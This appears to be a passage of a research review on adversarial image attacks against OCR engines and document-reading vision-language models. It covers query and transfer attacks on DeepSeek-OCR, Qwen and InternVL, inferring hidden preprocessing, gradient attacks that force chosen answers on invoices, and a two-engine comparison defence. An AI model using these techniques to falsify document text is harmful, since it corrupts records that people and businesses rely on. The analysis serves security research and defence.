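An untargeted attack counts as a success only if almost the whole page comes out differently, so zero successes doesn't mean that the engine read all nine pages correctly. An attacker who wants to spoil one invoice total needs to change much less.

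Sun and colleagues also attacked one of DeepSeek's own demonstration pages, which they left out of the count. The attacked page looked almost the same as the original, but the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. The engine repeatedly output a sentence about children in a classroom, then parts of its own prompt. The similarity was 0.0571, so even this page narrowly missed the threshold. The formula implies that about 1,000 characters of the clean text still had a match in the new output. DeepSeek-OCR has a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, so the repetition may have ended only because the model reached that limit.

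On another demonstration page, the researchers tried to make the engine output a chosen phrase. The phrase never appeared, but the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters.

It isn't clear how much the optimisation contributed to either error. Sun and colleagues planned to compare the attack with random noise, blur and JPEG compression, but hadn't finished those runs. The noise comparison is especially important because the attack's first step is so close to noise. They also hadn't checked whether the engine returns the same text when given the same clean page ten times. If it doesn't, some of the differences that guided the search were accidental. They hadn't tested whether the images transfer to other engines.

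The small query budget may partly explain the weak results. The query attack on bank cheques took thousands of calls, even though it could use the models' confidence. The attack on DeepSeek-OCR made 181 calls and used only the output text, so its failure is weak evidence that the model is hard to attack.

### What it costs to ignore preprocessing

The random shifts in this attack cover the full page image, although the engine resizes it before encoding. Some of each shift therefore cancels out when neighbouring pixels blend. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the cost of such a mismatch on image classifiers. They ran the same query attacks with and without knowledge of the preprocessing and compared the L2 distance each needed to cause an error. With an untargeted attack called HopSkipJump,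 the average distances were:

| Preprocessing | Attack that ignores it | Attack that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224, blending neighbours | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reducing brightness to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The result for resizing with single pixels follows almost exactly from the geometry. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels per side keeps about one pixel in 21. If an attack spreads its changes evenly, the L2 distance over the surviving pixels is smaller than the total by a factor of 1,024/224, or about 4.6. The attack therefore needs a total distance of about 4.6 × 3.6 = 16.5, which is what the researchers measured.

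To avoid wasting calls on changes the classifier never receives, the attacker runs the search at the size the classifier uses, then computes the smallest change to the original image that produces the same result after resizing. This doesn't work for JPEG or reduced brightness levels. For those, the attacker applies the same processing to each test image before submitting it, records which changes survive, and uses them as the search directions.

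Making more calls didn't make up for not knowing the preprocessing. In the targeted tests that Sitawarin and colleagues tracked over time, the distance stopped shrinking after about 10,000 calls and stayed larger than for attacks that took preprocessing into account. They conclude that getting the preprocessing right matters more than choosing a stronger attack.

An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing can work it out from the classifier's labels. The attacker starts with two images that differ by one brightness step in a single pixel but receive different labels. Almost any further change would give both the same label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step, such as a particular resize, and alters both images in a way that step would completely undo. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same input as before and the labels stay different; otherwise, at least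 one label will probably change.

On classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, identifying the preprocessing settings took an average of 49 calls for common resizing settings and 632 when the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels. It took 52 calls for cropping and 70 for JPEG. An attacker needs to do this only once per engine and can then use the result for every image.

The method might work well on OCR engines because their output gives more information than a single label. But layout analysis and deskewing depend on what is on the page, so the attacker can't describe them as one fixed operation. The engine also has to return the same text for the same image every time, or a changed output wouldn't show that the guess was wrong.

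### Transfer between vision-language models

If queries are too expensive, the attacker can compute the perturbation on another vision-language model. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* with models that answer questions about documents, which isn't quite OCR but still requires reading the page.

The attack covers each page with the repeated word "confidential" in faint grey and changes only the pixels inside the letters. It uses full access to the source model's encoder to make the page's vision tokens as different as possible from those of the clean page, so it doesn't depend on any particular question. Under attack, Qwen2.5-VL failed on 96.8% of the questions it had answered correctly before, and InternVL2.5 failed on 71.9%. Random changes of about the same strength inside the same letters caused failures on only 5.2% and 8.3%. People still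 judged the document text fully readable in about 98% of their ratings.

The researchers then gave the unchanged images to other models. The failure rates in per cent were:

| Source model | Receiving model | Plain watermark | Attacked watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, 8B | InternVL2.5, 2B | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA with Mistral | LLaVA with Vicuna | 24.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 6.1 | 17.1 |
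| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | InternVL2.5, 8B | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| InternVL2.5, 8B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 5.2 | 11.4 |

The numbers with B give each model's size in billions of parameters. The attack transferred well within two of the families but added only 3 to 6 percentage points between Qwen and InternVL. A similar encoder seems to help, but the Qwen pair shows that it isn't enough on its own. The encoders within the InternVL and Qwen pairs have different parameters, so these results don't show what happens when two engines share exactly the same encoder.

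Preprocessing may explain some of the differences. Qwen processes the page as a whole, while InternVL cuts it into 448-pixel tiles and adds a small overview image. When Han and colleagues shrank pages to at most 1,280 pixels on the longer side, Qwen's failure rate on images made to attack it fell from 97.6% to 16.6%, while InternVL's fell only from 72.0% to 48.9%. Images made for Qwen may therefore transfer badly, even to closely related models, because they depend on exact pixel positions. Optimising the images for several sizes raised Qwen's failure rate on the shrunken pages from 16.6% to 32.9%, still far below the rate at the original size.

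*Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* found a similarly uneven pattern in models that extract information from forms after OCR. Attacks computed on LayoutLMv3 lowered the scores of LayoutLMv2 and GeoLayoutLM by more than 50% on one dataset, while ERNIE-Layout never lost more than 7%. The study's attacks can also change recorded word positions, which an attacker who only submits an image to an OCR engine can't do directly.

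Shared encoders matter more as developers reuse published models. *OpticalRAG* (2026), a system that stores pages in compressed form for a language model to search, loads the encoder from DeepSeek-OCR and keeps its parameters fixed. If both systems prepare a page in the same way, a perturbation made for one produces the same vision tokens in the other. The output text could still differ because the later parts of the systems differ, so a shared encoder should help untargeted attacks more than targeted ones.

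DeepSeek-OCR takes part of its encoder from CLIP, but removes CLIP's first layer and feeds the remaining layers tokens from SAM instead of pixels. DeepSeek also trained the combined encoder further. An adversarial image made for the original CLIP has to pass through a different network before it reaches the shared part, so there is less reason to expect it to transfer.

These results favour learning how a closed engine preprocesses images before attacking it. That takes tens or hundreds of calls, but it can improve both of the other approaches, because a query attack can then search at the right scale and a surrogate attack can include the right resizing in its optimisation. Using a surrogate takes the least effort if it comes from the same family as the engine and any error will do. If the attacker needs the engine to output one exact text, the evidence for transfer is poor, so they will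 probably need queries, and the pilot on DeepSeek-OCR suggests that a few hundred may not be enough.

### When the attacker can download the engine

Sun and colleagues treated DeepSeek-OCR as a black box to imitate an attack on a commercial service, but DeepSeek has published the engine's code and parameters. Anyone who wants to attack a company that uses DeepSeek-OCR can download it and compute gradients directly. The company is therefore no safer if perturbations made for Tesseract or Qwen fail to transfer.

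*Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) shows how useful that access can be. The researchers attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two public models that answer questions about document images. The models' standard software doesn't pass gradients through all its preprocessing, so they rebuilt the resizing and normalisation in a form that does. They then saved the images and tested them on the unmodified models. On 1,000 invoices, they made Pix2Struct give a chosen answer to one question nearly 100% of the time, with pixel changes of at most 8 steps. With changes of up to 32 steps, Donut did so just under 80% of the time.

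The targets were short phrases such as "No Answer", and the attacker had to know the question in advance. Controlling several answers at once was much harder, and on Donut success was close to zero with as few as two. An attacker with full access may therefore be able to rewrite one amount, but perhaps not control the whole transcription of a page.

Access to gradients also helps against generative OCR models. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* gives an example in which a change too faint to notice made TrOCR read "not" as "now" in the handwritten sentence "A robot may not injure a human being". The search on DeepSeek-OCR never achieved such a small, plausible edit.

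### Comparing two engines

A company could run each page through two very different engines and have a person check any page where the outputs disagree. Poor transfer would help here, because an image made to produce a chosen text on one engine would usually produce something else on the other. Sun and colleagues mention checking output consistency only as future work, and there seems to be no published test of this defence with two general OCR engines.

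Chen and Xu's results give a rough idea of how many attacks comparing two OCR engines' outputs might catch. Of the 146 images that produced the target sentence on their source model, at most 31 also produced it on Tesseract, so a comparison would have exposed at least 115 (79%). The remaining images are dangerous because both engines may agree on the same wrong text. This is probably more likely when the target word looks like the original, as with "hire" and "fire".

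The comparison would also flag ordinary recognition errors. If each engine misreads 1% of words and their errors are independent, about six words on a 300-word page will differ. A company could limit the check to names, dates and amounts, where errors matter most. For faint perturbations, an engine that binarises the image would be a good second engine, because binarising removes most of the change before recognition. Tesseract's older engine would do this inexpensively on simple printed pages.

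An attacker who knows that the outputs of two engines are being compared can try to fool both. The query attack on bank cheques sometimes got past such a comparison, but the two models in that attack read different parts of the cheque. When two engines read the same word, the same pixels have to produce the same wrong text on both. An attacker with access to both engines could minimise the sum of their losses, but no published experiment shows how visible the changes would be on a page of text.
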